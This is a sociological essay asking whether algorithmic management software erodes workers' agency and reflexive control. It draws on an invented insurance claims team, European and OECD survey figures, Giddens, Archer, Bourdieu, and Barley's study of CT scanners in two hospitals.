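# Whether algorithmic infrastructures undermine human agency and reflexive control in organisations

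## The question, its terms and the argument to be tested

Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. The essay *Algorithmic Management* recounts that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues introduced the concept in 2015 to describe how Uber and Lyft managed a workforce of drivers outside ordinary employment. Insurers, banks, warehouses and hospitals now use similar software, and some of it also ranks customers and patients or makes decisions about them. Critics say that people in organisations that use these systems lose not only some freedom on the job but also the ability to choose, to reflect on what they are doing and to change it.

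### A claims team

An invented insurer has a household claims team of twelve handlers and a manager, who work with software from an outside vendor. The software orders the queue, so handlers receive the next claim instead of picking one. It scores each claim's fraud risk from 0 to 100 and proposes whether to pay, investigate or refuse it. It also sets a time target, nine minutes for a simple claim, and shows the manager how often each handler meets it. A handler may override the proposal by choosing a reason from a menu and writing a note, but the time this takes counts towards the target.

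A claim for a leaking ceiling arrives with a score of 84 and a proposal to investigate, which would delay payment for weeks. The score is higher because the customer has claimed twice before in two years. The handler opens the old files and finds that all three leaks came from one pipe joint, which the insurer's own contractor had repaired badly. She can pay the claim and miss her target, or accept the proposal.

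In sociology, structure means the rules, resources, roles and relations that shape what people in an organisation can do. Here it includes the policy wording, the repair budget, the manager's power to assign work and the software's settings. Agency is the capacity, within a structure, to act intentionally and to have acted otherwise. The handler exercises agency whichever button she presses, because people can have agency while constrained. The sociologists Anthony Giddens and Margaret Archer disagree about whether anyone can study structure and agency separately.

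The phrase "to have acted otherwise" is difficult to apply. If an override takes her forty seconds, she plainly could have done it, but if she would lose her job for making three a week, the permission is worth much less. No definition settles how severe the consequences must be before she counts as unable to override, and much of the disagreement about these systems is over where to draw that line.

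Discretion is narrower than agency. It is the authority to decide a case on one's own judgement, and an employer can grant it or take it away. A handler with no right to override would have lost her discretion over the leaking ceiling, but she could still complain, work slowly, resign or tell the customer how to appeal.

Reflexivity is people's consideration of their own aims and actions in the light of their circumstances. The handler is being reflexive when she wonders, after the fifth such claim in a week, whether she is helping customers or wearing them down, even though her doubts may change nothing. Reflexive control is the ability of an organisation's members to examine how it works, including its systems and goals, and to change it. The claims team would have it if the handlers could collect the botched-repair cases, find out why earlier claims weigh so heavily in the score, and get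 the weighting changed. They might also get the insurer to ask whether nine minutes is a sensible target. A single handler cannot do this alone, because it takes information, colleagues, a meeting where somebody listens and a person with the power to alter the settings.

### When software becomes infrastructure

A handler who adds up repair costs in a spreadsheet is using a tool. She uses it for one task, closes it and decides for herself what to do with the total. The claims software is different, and the usual account of the difference comes from Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder's *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), a study of a computer system for biologists working on a nematode worm. Star and Ruhleder thought it more useful to ask when something becomes infrastructure than what infrastructure is, and they listed eight properties of infrastructure.

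One is embeddedness, which means that infrastructure sits inside other technologies and social arrangements. The claims software draws on the policy database, triggers payments and feeds the calculation of bonuses, so replacing it would mean reworking all of those. People also take infrastructure for granted. They do not reassemble it for each task, and newcomers learn it as part of joining the group, so a new handler learns the software along with "how we do claims". People notice infrastructure when it breaks. If the scoring service fails and claims arrive in no order, the team may discover that it has no agreed way of ranking them.

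Star and Ruhleder also insisted that what counts as infrastructure depends on the person and the practice. A cook takes the water system for granted, but a plumber works on it. Similarly, the fraud score is background to the handler, while an engineer at the vendor looks at its workings every day. So handlers taking the score for granted does not show that nobody can examine it, since the people who can may simply work for another company.

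An algorithmic infrastructure is connected software, data and rules that an organisation's daily work depends on and that allocate, rank, score or decide. This only partly overlaps with algorithmic management. The queue and the time target are used to manage the handler. The fraud score and the proposed decision also narrow the handler's choices, but they are about the customer.

### How common such systems are

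Several surveys have estimated how many firms use algorithmic management, but none has done so for algorithmic infrastructures in this sense. The estimates for algorithmic management range from about one in seven firms to nine in ten, largely because the surveys counted different things.

The highest figures come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, summarised in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The survey counted fifteen kinds of software as tools, from programs that only record working time to programs that sanction poor performance. The OECD attributes the high rates to this broad definition, but this does not fully explain them, because more than three-quarters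 of the American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen.

Workers report lower numbers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, analyses telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries. The interviewers asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that supervisors normally do. They asked about monitoring separately. About 24% of workers had their shifts or rosters allocated this way, and 21% their tasks. Some 12% were automatically ranked against colleagues. Only 5% said that a device set their speed of work, the practice closest to the claims team's nine minutes.

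A newer report, *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, uses interviews with employees from 2024. Eurofound reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees, allocates the tasks of 18% and determines the hours of 10%. These figures are close to the Joint Research Centre's on tasks but differ widely on hours, which may be due to wording. The Joint Research Centre asked about rosters that reach workers automatically through a digital device, so some respondents may have counted a roster that a manager wrote and an app delivered.

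The most recent count of firms is a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick opinion poll for the European Commission, published on 14 October 2026. Of the small, medium and mid-sized companies it covered, 42% already used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, though most users called their use limited and experimental. The definition was again wide. dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) reports that it included systems with or without AI, whether they made decisions or only recommendations. The most common application was customer service, which need not involve managing anybody. The Brussels Times reports that 36% of users monitored performance, which would be about 15% of all the firms polled. That is close to an older estimate, much lower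 than 42%, cited by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), from a 2024 survey on workplace risks that put algorithmic management at 14.5% of firms.

Roughly a fifth of European employees appear to have tasks allocated by software, and far more appear to work in firms with at least some software of this kind. Insurers are likely to use it. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues identify a pattern, combining monitoring of computer activity with automatic evaluation, that covers about 9% of EU workers and is most common in finance and insurance. They found no clear link between this pattern and worse working conditions, but the roughly 2% of workers subject to every form of monitoring and algorithmic management reported more stress and less autonomy. The spread of these systems is therefore poor evidence of harm, and even weaker evidence about reflexive control, because the published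 figures do not show whether anyone at work could get the system changed.

### The argument

The case against algorithmic infrastructures has four premises:

1. People control an organisation only if those who act in it, singly and together, can examine what they do and change it.
2. Algorithmic infrastructures settle what people see, what they may choose and what others judge them by, before such examination takes place.
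3. The people entitled to intervene mostly cannot do so effectively, or do not.
4. The organisation comes to depend on the system until it can no longer question it.

If all four are true, people may go on making decisions all day in an organisation that they no longer control.

Premise 1 is about what control means, and not everyone will accept it. Under it, the handlers are among the people whose examination matters, partly because they are the ones who learn about the bad pipe joint. A shareholder might disagree and say that the insurer is under control as long as the board sets its goals and the claims department meets them, whatever the handlers can or cannot examine. The words "singly and together" matter because an organisation could be full of people with private doubts and still have no way of acting on them.

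Premise 2 is about timing. Before the handler has thought about the leaking ceiling, the software has put it in front of her, limited the proposals to three and started the clock. A commentary in the online magazine Social Europe describes the same thing at the level of the firm. Unions and employers have traditionally bargained over targets, task allocation and disciplinary rules. When an employer buys these built into a vendor's software, they start to look like technical necessities and become hard to challenge.

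British call centres in telecoms and finance offer a real parallel to the claims team. Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* draws on a survey of more than 700 workers there in November 2025 and on interviews with union representatives. Constant voice recording covered 81.3% of the agents, typically with software that analyses the sentiment of the call. Some saw their scores fall without explanation, and representatives said the resulting measures could affect up to 40% of variable pay. In some centres an agent can ask a manager to review a bad score. Elsewhere that is difficult, so the software determines more in some workplaces than in others.

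One obvious objection is that a claims manual on paper also settles choices in advance. In *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts*, Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022) treat algorithmic management as a continuation of bureaucracy and of scientific management, the older practice of dividing work into measured steps. In their account, the capacity to collect and process information has grown, and with it the ability to control complicated work. The critics therefore need to show that this difference in capacity matters for reflection. Otherwise, their argument would apply equally to any rulebook.

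Premise 3 is an empirical claim that depends heavily on the word "mostly". In the October Eurobarometer, 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Eurobarometru*. But the handler who accepts every proposal to meet her target also "takes the decision", so the figure doesn't show how much her part matters. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers using such tools reported unclear accountability when a decision goes wrong, and 27% reported that they could not follow the tools' logic. Those are substantial minorities, but well short of "mostly". Legal requirements for human oversight, an arrangement in which people monitor a system and may intervene in it, tend to rest on the assumption that the premise is false or that employers can make it false.

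Premise 4 adds the effect of time. Handlers who once ranked claims by eye retire, new ones never learn how, and after some years the insurer cannot say what it would do without the score. This premise has less direct support. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite Gemma Newlands's argument that organisations which hand monitoring and management to algorithms come to rely heavily on them and become less able to decide fairly and accurately, but Newlands was writing about digital labour platforms. According to *Algorithmic Management*, research on other workplaces is still mostly about warehouses, and researchers have described what the software can do but neglected the bargaining that decides how firms use it.

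### Three things an organisation could lose

Human control in an organisation includes a worker's discretion, a manager's authority and the organisation's power to change its own rules. Critics often treat these as one thing when they speak of a general loss of human control, but any of them can be lost without the others being lost.

If the insurer removes the override button, the handlers lose their discretion over claims, but the insurer itself may lose nothing, and its executives may gain more control over what the team does. Baiocco and colleagues expect roughly this in ordinary workplaces, where they say algorithmic management tends to centralise knowledge and control.

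The manager's authority is the power to assign, judge and reward work. If the software ranks the handlers and the ranking determines their bonuses, the manager only announces the results. *Algorithmic Management* quotes a study of Amazon in which management "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". In the OECD survey, however, some 60% of managers said that the tools had improved their decisions, and the reasons included greater autonomy in making them. The managers were judging their own decisions, so the figure deserves some caution, but it counts against the idea that managers and workers always lose together.

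Now suppose that the insurer keeps the override button and has an attentive manager, but its contract lets only the vendor change the weightings in the fraud score. Each handler can correct the claim in front of her, but nobody at the insurer can stop customers with botched repairs from getting the same high scores next month. An insurer that wrote its own software could change the weightings in an afternoon, but might do so without asking any of the handlers. Its executives could then change the rules, while the team that found the bad pipe joint would still have no say in them.

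## Structure, agency and change in Giddens and Archer

A claims handler who follows a rule she had no say in helps to keep it going, because a rule that nobody followed would soon lapse. Two British sociologists, Anthony Giddens and Margaret Archer, disagreed mainly about how much weight this deserves. Giddens held that people make and remake structure whenever they act. Archer replied that the structure people face is mostly the work of others who acted earlier, and that explaining it requires keeping structure and agency separate. Both thought that people can reflect on what they do and change it, so their theories can be used to test premise 1, that control of an organisation depends on this ability.

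### Giddens: structure in use

In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens (1984) wanted to resolve a dispute between two kinds of sociology. Functionalists and structuralists explained conduct by the society around people and said little about their reasons, while interpretative sociologists started from those reasons and said little about constraint. Giddens proposed to study practices that people repeat across time and space, such as handling claims. His structuration theory is an account of how people reproduce or alter structure by drawing on it when they act.

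In Giddens's theory, structure consists of rules and resources. A rule is a procedure that a person can apply to new cases, whether or not she can state it. Giddens took this idea from Wittgenstein's example of one person writing down a series of numbers while another works out how it continues. Understanding the series means being able to continue it, which a person may manage without knowing the formula, or fail to do even though she can recite it. Written regulations are only interpretations of rules in this sense. The insurer's manual may allow an override whenever the file justifies one, while in practice handlers follow a rule of overriding only if the customer is likely to complain. Giddens thought that such minor everyday procedures often shape conduct more deeply than formal law does. Resources give people power over things, as the repair budget does, or over other people, as the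 manager's authority to assign work does.

Giddens argued that structural properties are "both medium and outcome of the practices they recursively organize", and he called this the duality of structure. His usual example is language. Someone who speaks correct English uses its grammar to make herself understood and unintentionally helps to keep that grammar in existence. Similarly, a handler who relies on the fraud score to get through her queue confirms that this is how the insurer does claims. On this account, structure exists only in what people do and in what they remember about how to do it. Giddens admitted that the comparison with language has limits, since English speakers share more or less the same rules and members of other social systems often do not.

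People routinely keep track of their own actions, other people's actions and their surroundings, which Giddens called reflexive monitoring. It demands less than reflexivity as defined earlier, since a driver can monitor her steering without considering why she is making the journey. Much of the knowledge involved is practical consciousness, which covers what people know how to do but do not put into words, whereas discursive consciousness covers what they can put into words. Giddens saw no fixed barrier between the two and thought that people can usually explain most of what they do if asked, though others seldom ask unless the conduct looks odd.

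People who can explain their own conduct may still not know what it leads to. Giddens illustrated this with 5-pence and 10-pence pieces scattered at random on a chessboard. The pieces stand for households that feel no hostility towards the other group but do not want to be in a minority where they live. Each piece moves until at least half its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up sharply segregated, although no household wanted that. Giddens called the result "everyone's doing and no one's". When such consequences shape the conditions under which people next act, a practice can last for years without anyone intending it.

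Giddens defines agency by what people are able to do, not by what they intend. Someone who spills her coffee by accident has still spilled it, and she is an agent because she could have acted differently and what she does makes a difference. He argued that people who "have no choice" are still acting, since complying with a demand is unlike a reflex such as blinking at a sudden movement.

It follows that nobody who acts is wholly without power. Superiors and subordinates depend on each other, and every form of dependence gives subordinates some means of influencing the people above them. Giddens called this the dialectic of control. The insurer, for example, relies on handlers to notice things in a file that the score leaves out. But Giddens claimed only that subordinates have some power, which may be tiny. In *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, a later part of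 the same book, Giddens (1984) added that the use subordinates can make of their resources differs greatly between settings. A handler with a strong union and a handler who can only resign, in a town with no other employer, both have power in his sense, and the concept does little to distinguish them.

### Archer: structure comes first

Archer's objection was about time, and it grew out of her research on schools. In the mid-1960s, England and France both had schools, universities, teachers, students and textbooks, but only France ran its system centrally. *Contributions to realist social theory*, an interview about Archer's career (Archer and Morgan, 2020), describes how this difference affected change. English teachers could start changes themselves and outside bodies could negotiate others, so education changed in small steps. In France most changes had to go through national politics,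 so reform stopped and started with legislation, and there were outbursts of direct action. A young teacher in Lyon in 1965 had inherited a centralised system that earlier groups had fought over, among them the Churches, which had once controlled schooling and kept fighting after losing control of it.

Archer inferred from this that structure exists before the actions that transform it, and that the transformed structure comes after those actions. A researcher can therefore separate structure from agency and examine how each affects the other over time, a procedure she called analytical dualism.

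Her morphogenetic cycle divides an episode of change into three phases, with four points in time to mark them off:

- **T1, conditioning.** People find themselves in a structure that most of them did not choose. It gives some of them an interest in keeping things as they are and others an interest in change. These interests belong to positions, such as head teacher or bishop, and people who act against them are likely to suffer for it.
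- **T2 to T3, interaction.** Individuals and groups pursue what they want, with or against one another. They do not simply carry out the interests of their positions, because they have powers of their own and people in the same circumstances act differently.
- **T4, elaboration or persistence.** The structure has changed, and the cycle counts as morphogenesis, or it has stayed as it was, which is morphostasis. Either way, T4 is the T1 of the next cycle.

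Researchers usually work backwards through the cycle. They start with a puzzling outcome at T4, such as the difference between the two school systems, and ask who did what between T2 and T3. Then they go back to T1 to find out why those people wanted what they wanted. They have to know the history to answer the questions the scheme raises.

Conflict between groups from T2 to T3, however fierce, does not necessarily change the system. Archer took this point from the sociologist David Lockwood, who distinguished relations between groups from relations between the parts of a system. Transformation becomes likely when groups are in conflict and the system's parts also fit badly together.

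People change along with the structure, which Archer called double morphogenesis. A new state school system redivides the population into those with an interest in maintaining it and those with an interest in changing it, and most people don't choose their side. It also creates new positions. In *Human Beings, Social Agents and Social Actors*, a commentary on Archer, the sociologist Carrigan (2013) stresses that groups remake themselves as they remake their surroundings. The new positions reflect the concessions each side made, so they may match nobody's original plan.

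Archer used the term "conflationary" for theories that fail to keep structure and agency apart. Downwards conflation reduces agency to structure, as when a critic writes as if the software produced handlers' decisions. Upwards conflation reduces structure to agency, and a vendor who insists that its product changes nothing because "people decide" comes close to it. Giddens avoided both, but Archer accused him of central conflation, which makes structure and agency inseparable. Scambler, in *Sketches From a Sociologist's Career*, agrees with her that all three rule out investigating how much structure and agency each influence the other.

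### The internal conversation

If structure does not determine what people do, why do they respond to it differently? Archer attributed the differences to reflexivity, which she described as an ability that all normal people share and regularly use. She thought that people exercise it in an internal conversation, in which they ask themselves questions and answer them. This conversation is fallible, sometimes unrealistic, and partly made up of images.

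*The Morphogenetic Paradigm* (Adi, 2023) describes the conversation as moving from discernment through deliberation to dedication. A person works out what matters to her, considers how to rank concerns that conflict, and commits herself to a way of living with them. Archer sorted the concerns into physical well-being, competence at practical tasks and self-worth among other people. The handler with the leaking ceiling might have a headache, take pride in reading files properly and dread dragging down the team's figures. The insurer's rules do not rank these concerns for her.

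Archer conducted in-depth interviews for three books on reflexivity and concluded that people practise it in different ways. Carrigan (2013), in *The Reflexive Imperative and Internal Conversation*, reproduces her definitions of four modes. In communicative reflexivity, people need others to confirm and complete their thinking before they act, so a handler would talk the claim over with a colleague. In autonomous reflexivity, people go straight from private thought to action. In meta-reflexivity, people are critical of their own earlier thinking and of what action in society can achieve, so a handler might wonder whether to work in insurance at all. In fractured reflexivity, the internal conversation produces no plan and worsens distress and disorientation. Most people use all four at different times, but Archer thought that one usually dominates. She thought that which one dominates depends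 partly on how close people stay to family and friends.

If Archer was right, the same working conditions would affect colleagues unequally. Among handlers who work alone at home, those who usually reason with others would have more trouble finishing a line of thought than those who reason by themselves.

The emphasis on inner speech may still be too narrow. *Reflexive Dialogues*, a biographical interview study, argues that people also reflect in conversation with others and in writing. The study is about personal reflexivity, but the point matters even more in organisations, because colleagues can only respond to a doubt that somebody has expressed.

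### The claims team under both theories

Giddens would begin with what the handlers know and do. They know which proposals are worth questioning and how many overrides the manager will tolerate, even if they have never said so aloud. He would then look for consequences they have not noticed. Suppose the handlers accept doubtful proposals to finish within nine minutes. The manager sees on her screen that most simple claims are finished in time, so she concludes that the target is reasonable and keeps it. The handlers face the same pressure the next day, partly because they gave in to it the day before. Nobody designed this, and a handler who sees only her own queue has no reason to suspect it.

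Giddens distinguished loops of this kind from what he called reflexive self-regulation, in which people in strategic positions select and use information to maintain or change a system. The manager could do this by checking how many quick decisions lead to complaints.

Archer would date the stages of this case. At T1, say three years ago, the insurer signed a contract that lets only the vendor change the weightings. Most of the present handlers had not yet joined. The contract and the bonus scheme left people with different interests. The manager gains from fast decisions, the repair contractor gains if nobody counts its failures, and the handlers lose money when they stop to read old files. At T2, the handler who found the bad pipe joint starts comparing files with her colleagues. They bring twenty cases to the manager, the repairs department disputes eight of them, and the vendor quotes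 a price for changing the score. By T4, the insurer may have paid to change the score so that leaks after a failed repair no longer raise it, or it may have renewed the contract without changes.

The handlers would be changed whether they won or lost. If they won, they might have a spokesperson, a shared file of cases and a habit of meeting. If they lost, some would have left and the rest would have learned not to bother. Lockwood's distinction suggests that the outcome might depend on whether parts of the insurer are working against each other. The insurer can ignore twelve angry handlers for years, but if its complaints department keeps paying compensation for delays that its claims department causes, somebody in finance will eventually notice.

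The diagnoses differ most over the contract. It can bind a handler who has never heard of it, and nothing she does at her desk keeps it in force. Even if all twelve handlers understood the score perfectly, the weightings would stay the same until somebody with the authority to renegotiate did so. Archer's questions lead a researcher directly to that person. Giddens could accurately describe the contract as an unacknowledged condition of the handlers' action, but his emphasis on how people reproduce structure in daily practice gives a researcher less reason to look for the meeting three years ago.

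His approach explains the override button better. The written rules permit overrides, so someone who studied only the contract and the manual would conclude that the handlers have plenty of discretion. One has to know how the handlers work to find out that they hardly use the button, and what they think would happen if they did.

### Whether structure is separate from people

Critics have disputed Archer's separation of structure from agency for decades. In *Against Structure* (1999), the sociologist Anthony King argued that the idea of an autonomous social structure is contradictory and that society consists only of individuals and their relations. If he is right, the "contract" that stops the handlers is really other people, including the executives who signed it, the lawyers who would enforce it and the engineers who would refuse a claims handler's request. The philosopher Rom Harré, whose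 position Mouzelis discusses, accepted that social structures exist but denied that they can cause anything because, in his view, only human agents have causal powers.

Archer agreed that structures depend on human activity at every moment and work only through people, but she denied that this makes them irrelevant as causes. In the interview with Morgan, she compared critics who think it does to someone who believes that the wires entering a house are wholly responsible for its lights and that the power station is irrelevant. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a power station plainly exists apart from the wires, while the critics deny that structure exists apart from people.

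Archer has a better argument, which is that the actions of people now dead can constrain the living. The people who centralised French education were dead by 1965, but what they had done still limited what teachers could do. King can accept this by saying that the teachers were constrained by earlier individuals and by contemporaries who carried on their arrangements. That preserves the order of events, which is all that the diagnosis of the claims team needs. The handlers should write to the same people whether or not structure is also a distinct kind of thing, with properties that no individual has.

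Defenders of Giddens reply that he never denied any of this. He wrote that the structured properties of social systems can stretch away in time and space, beyond the control of any individual. He also distinguished structure (rules and resources) from social systems (the relations that people reproduce as regular practices), and a system can predate the people who join it. Rob Stones, in *Structuration Theory* (2005), made the sequence explicit by dividing structuration into the external conditions a person faces, the person's internal knowledge and dispositions, their action, and its outcomes. His version keeps most of Giddens's theory but separates what comes before action from what comes after it, as Archer does.

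*Morphogenesis in Complex Adaptive Sociocultural Systems* (2026) partly rejects both Giddens's and Archer's positions. It accepts that an analytic distinction between structures and actors is sometimes appropriate, and notes that Giddens occasionally drew one too. But it argues that Archer, in practice, treated the two as more substantially distinct than is defensible. It prefers the approach of Walter Buckley, the systems theorist from whom Archer borrowed the word "morphogenesis". Buckley rejected any such substantial distinction and, the article argues, also avoided the problems that Archer found in structuration theory.

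Some of the criticism of Archer rests on partial reading. Carrigan (2025) complains that Will Atkinson grouped her with Giddens and other sociologists who see modern life as increasingly individualised, without citing anything she wrote before 2000. Her work on education had dealt with whole systems, institutions and persons from the start. Archer (2024) replies to her critics in her final book, *Morphogenesis Answers Its Critics*, which was published after her death and gives each critic a chapter.

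### The objection from habit

Giddens and Archer both assume that people can think about their circumstances. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu put more weight on what people do without thinking. He used the term habitus for the lasting dispositions that people acquire from the conditions they grow up in, and which incline them to see, judge and act in certain ways. For example, two claims handlers might both distrust a vendor's fraud score. One whose parents argued with officials and won might write to the vendor because she learned to expect an answer, while one who learned as a child that asking makes trouble might never think of writing.

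This is a serious problem for Archer, because the habitus may already have determined which questions enter the internal conversation. It is also a problem for premise 1, because an insurer could give every handler the same right to question the system but hear only from those whose upbringing had taught them to use it. Partly for these reasons, *Ultimate concerns in late modernity* turns to Bourdieu and criticises Archer for treating conscious inner conversation as the motor of society.

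Archer accepted that people have habits. Carrigan (2013) explains in *The Reflexive Imperative and Habit(us)* that she thought habitus guides people well only where society is stable and closely integrated. Parents could once hand down ways of acting that would still work when their children grew up. Where circumstances change quickly, inherited dispositions mislead, and people have to work out for themselves what to do. Archer called this the reflexive imperative. Bourdieu used the term hysteresis for the mismatch between people's dispositions and changed conditions, and Carrigan (2016) suggests in *An Archerian reading of Bourdieu* that Archer in effect claimed that hysteresis has become normal.

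Some evidence from Sri Lanka supports Archer. Wimalasena and Marks (2019), in *Habitus and reflexivity in tandem?*, collected 75 work and life histories there and found that people increasingly reflected even on keeping up traditional practices. They concluded that habitus is an unreliable guide to social action even in a society that others label traditional. But someone telling her life story to a researcher has to find reasons for what she did, including things she may have done without thinking. Archer's own interviews have the same weakness. Giddens had already observed that people mostly put their reasons into words when somebody asks.

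The claim about speed is also less secure. Archer wrote in 2007 that change was "now too rapid" for one generation to pass on appropriate practices to the next. Yet *Margaret Archer on social change* (2014), which discusses a later volume by Archer and her collaborators, reports that they consider talk of speed uninformative unless it specifies what is changing and which clock measures it. Her earlier statement seems open to the same objection.

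Even if Archer was right about childhood, adults form new habits at work. A handler whose upbringing did not prepare her for fraud scores may puzzle over each one in her first month, but by her second month accept anything below 30 without looking. Rapid change between generations does not prevent such habits and may even help them form, because a newcomer has no older routine to compare with the new one.

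Another objection is that people who share a way of thinking cannot step outside it. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard wrote in 1937 that a member of the Azande, a people of central Africa, "cannot think that his thought is wrong". Archer and Morgan discuss this sentence, and Archer calls it an obvious fallacy. People may share ideas that contradict each other, and anyone who holds them may notice the contradiction. An insurer's staff might all accept that they should treat customers fairly and that repeated claims call for suspicion. A handler needs no new beliefs to see that these two clash in the case of the leaking ceiling, where the customer claimed repeatedly only after the insurer's contractor had botched the repair.

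### Skilled work without reflection

Mustafa Emirbayer and Ann Mische, in *What Is Agency?* (1998), treated habit and reflection as parts of the same thing, whereas Bourdieu and Archer can both give the impression that more of one means less of the other. They divided agency into three elements, each with a different relation to time. Habit takes up past patterns of thought and action, imagination produces possible futures, and judgement chooses among possible actions in light of the present situation. All three are present in any action, though one usually matters most, and the balance shifts with circumstances. Even habit involves some activity, since a person has to recognise which of her routines suits the situation.

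For example, an experienced handler opens a photograph of a stained ceiling and knows within a second that somebody has painted over an older stain. She recognises this mostly by habit, because she has seen hundreds of ceilings, and she would struggle to say how she could tell. She then uses her imagination to consider whether the first repair failed, and decides that finding out is worth five minutes.

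Most of her day consists of the first part only, which clearly counts as agency by Giddens's standard. She could have acted otherwise, and her action makes a difference. She doesn't need an explicit reason, just as someone continuing a number series doesn't need to state the formula. Archer should agree, despite her emphasis on inner speech. Adi quotes Archer's account of the "habitual body", in which past practical accomplishments settle as skill and make it possible to think about the future. If that account is right, reflection depends on skills that people exercise without reflecting.

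It would be odd to deny agency to a surgeon or pianist performing at their best, even if they are not reflecting on what they do. But if unreflective work counts as agency, a handler who clicks "accept" on every claim while listening to the radio seems to exercise it too, since she could have clicked something else.

The two handlers differ in what would make them stop. The skilled handler pays no conscious attention to most files, but an odd stain or a familiar address interrupts her. The clicking handler would accept the same proposal whatever the photograph showed. In Giddens's terms, the first is still monitoring what she does, while the second has largely stopped monitoring the claim, though presumably still keeps track of the time. Both are agents, but only the first contributes anything to the decision. Agency in the minimal sense is therefore a poor measure of what a worker could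 lose, because workers keep it through nearly every loss.

Skill is also not enough for reflexive control. The experienced handler can correct the claim in front of her, but no one can raise her hunch about ceiling stains at a meeting until she has described it. Giddens thought people can put much of their practical knowledge into words. Doing so takes time, a reason to try and someone who asks, and an employer can withhold all of these without reducing the worker's skill.

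### How much of premise 1 survives

Giddens and Archer tried to explain how societies persist and change, not to define when an organisation is under control. Their theories therefore cannot prove that control requires people who, "singly and together", can examine what they do and change it. But the theories and the objections to them do rule out some readings of the premise.

Reflexive control requires that the members of an organisation can still notice when something about a practice seems wrong, and can then examine it. It does not require them to examine everything they do. No organisation has ever worked that way, and one that tried would soon stop functioning.

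The premise also cannot require that changes turn out as people intended. Giddens thought that people make history through intentional acts but that its course follows nobody's intention, and Archer thought that the outcome of a struggle seldom matches what any group wanted. If the insurer corrects the score for botched repairs, fraudsters may learn to falsely blame a plumber. The insurer would still control the score if it could find this out and change the score again.

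It is harder to say who must be able to do the examining. Giddens defined control as the capability of some people to influence the circumstances in which others act. That definition supports the view of a shareholder who is content as long as the board is in charge. The board might even practise reflexive self-regulation alone, if it had good information.

But the handlers hold much of the relevant information as practical knowledge. Directors who have never heard of the pipe joint will not commission a report on it. They could still learn about it without giving the handlers any power, for instance by paying auditors to reread a sample of refused claims. So the strict version of premise 1, that everyone who acts in the organisation must also be able to change it, is too strong. Workers may have a right to a say in the rules that govern them, but that argument is about fairness or democracy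 and would hold even if the board were perfectly informed.

The words "singly and together" are easier to defend. Archer distinguished primary agents, who share a position but have not organised, from corporate agents, who have organised and know what they want. Twelve handlers with the same private doubt are primary agents. They may affect the insurer, for example if several resign in the same month, but the board would see only a rise in staff turnover and might respond by raising pay. If they collect their cases and ask for a particular change, they act as corporate agents, and the board has to respond to the request, even if it refuses.

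Premise 1 would therefore be more defensible as the claim that people control an organisation only if those who do its work can notice and report problems, and their reports reach people able and willing to change the rules.

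## Whether technology is used, constrains or acts

The contract that keeps the insurer from changing its fraud score is plainly part of structure. The software is harder to classify. Handlers use it as a tool, but its settings limit them much as the contract does, and it goes on ranking claims when nobody is at work. Researchers disagree about what technology contributes to action, and the answer affects whether a system could undermine anyone's agency. If a system's effects arise from how people use it, critics should object to the use. If it constrains people because it was there before them, it can take away their agency as a bad contract can. If agency belongs to people and things together, as some researchers hold, it is hard to say what a system could take away.

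### Two hospitals and one kind of scanner

In the 1950s and 1960s, many organisational theorists saw an organisation's structure as an effect of its technology. Leonardi and Barley (2010), in *What's Under Construction Here*, trace this view to Joan Woodward, who found in 1958 that production systems explained much of the variation in how British manufacturers organised themselves. Stephen Barley's own 1986 study helped to discredit it. He observed two Massachusetts hospitals as they introduced CT scanners.

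Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*, describe Barley's study in detail. He shadowed the radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, and the technologists, who run the machines. His observations began before the scanners arrived and continued for nearly nine months after they came into use. He sorted the exchanges between the two groups into recurring "scripts" and calculated what percentage of operational decisions the doctors made.

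Suburban began with a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and two technologists who did not. The technologists asked practical questions, the radiologist explained his preferences, and within three weeks they were solving problems together. Then five radiologists with no CT experience began rotating through the unit. Technologists taught them discreetly and sometimes interpreted scans for them. The radiologists, anxious about making a serious mistake, blamed technologists for faults in the equipment. They eventually retreated to their office, and the technologists took over the routine decisions.

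Urban relied on two doctors who knew the field and eight technologists from X-ray and other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders, usually without reasons, contradicted their own orders and took over the controls. The technologists saw no method in this, so they kept asking what to do next, which convinced the doctors that they were not trying to learn. After four weeks the doctors stayed out of the scanning area to encourage independence. The technologists followed them to their office with questions, which the doctors answered with derision, and two weeks later the doctors came back. Technologists gained real discretion only after the hospital transferred the four whom the doctors thought least competent and inexperienced radiologists began to rotate through. These radiologists openly asked for help, but they stayed to guide the scans.

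Barley suggested that the distribution of expertise might explain such differences. Black and colleagues simulated this idea, with doctors and technologists who learn by scanning and whose relative knowledge affects how they work together afterwards. In the model, a hospital benefits soonest when the two groups are about equally expert at operating the machine. By the same reasoning, two insurers could buy identical claims software and end up with very different teams, depending on whether the handlers or their manager understood the score better.

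A reanalysis by Hunter (2010), *Same technology, different outcome*, weakens Barley's claim that the same machine led to different structures. Using different statistical assumptions, Hunter found no difference in how fast the departments decentralised or how many phases they went through. The scanner might even have pushed both hospitals in the same direction, although the arrival of inexperienced doctors at both could also have done so. The reanalysis does not affect Barley's observations of the discreet lessons and the derision.

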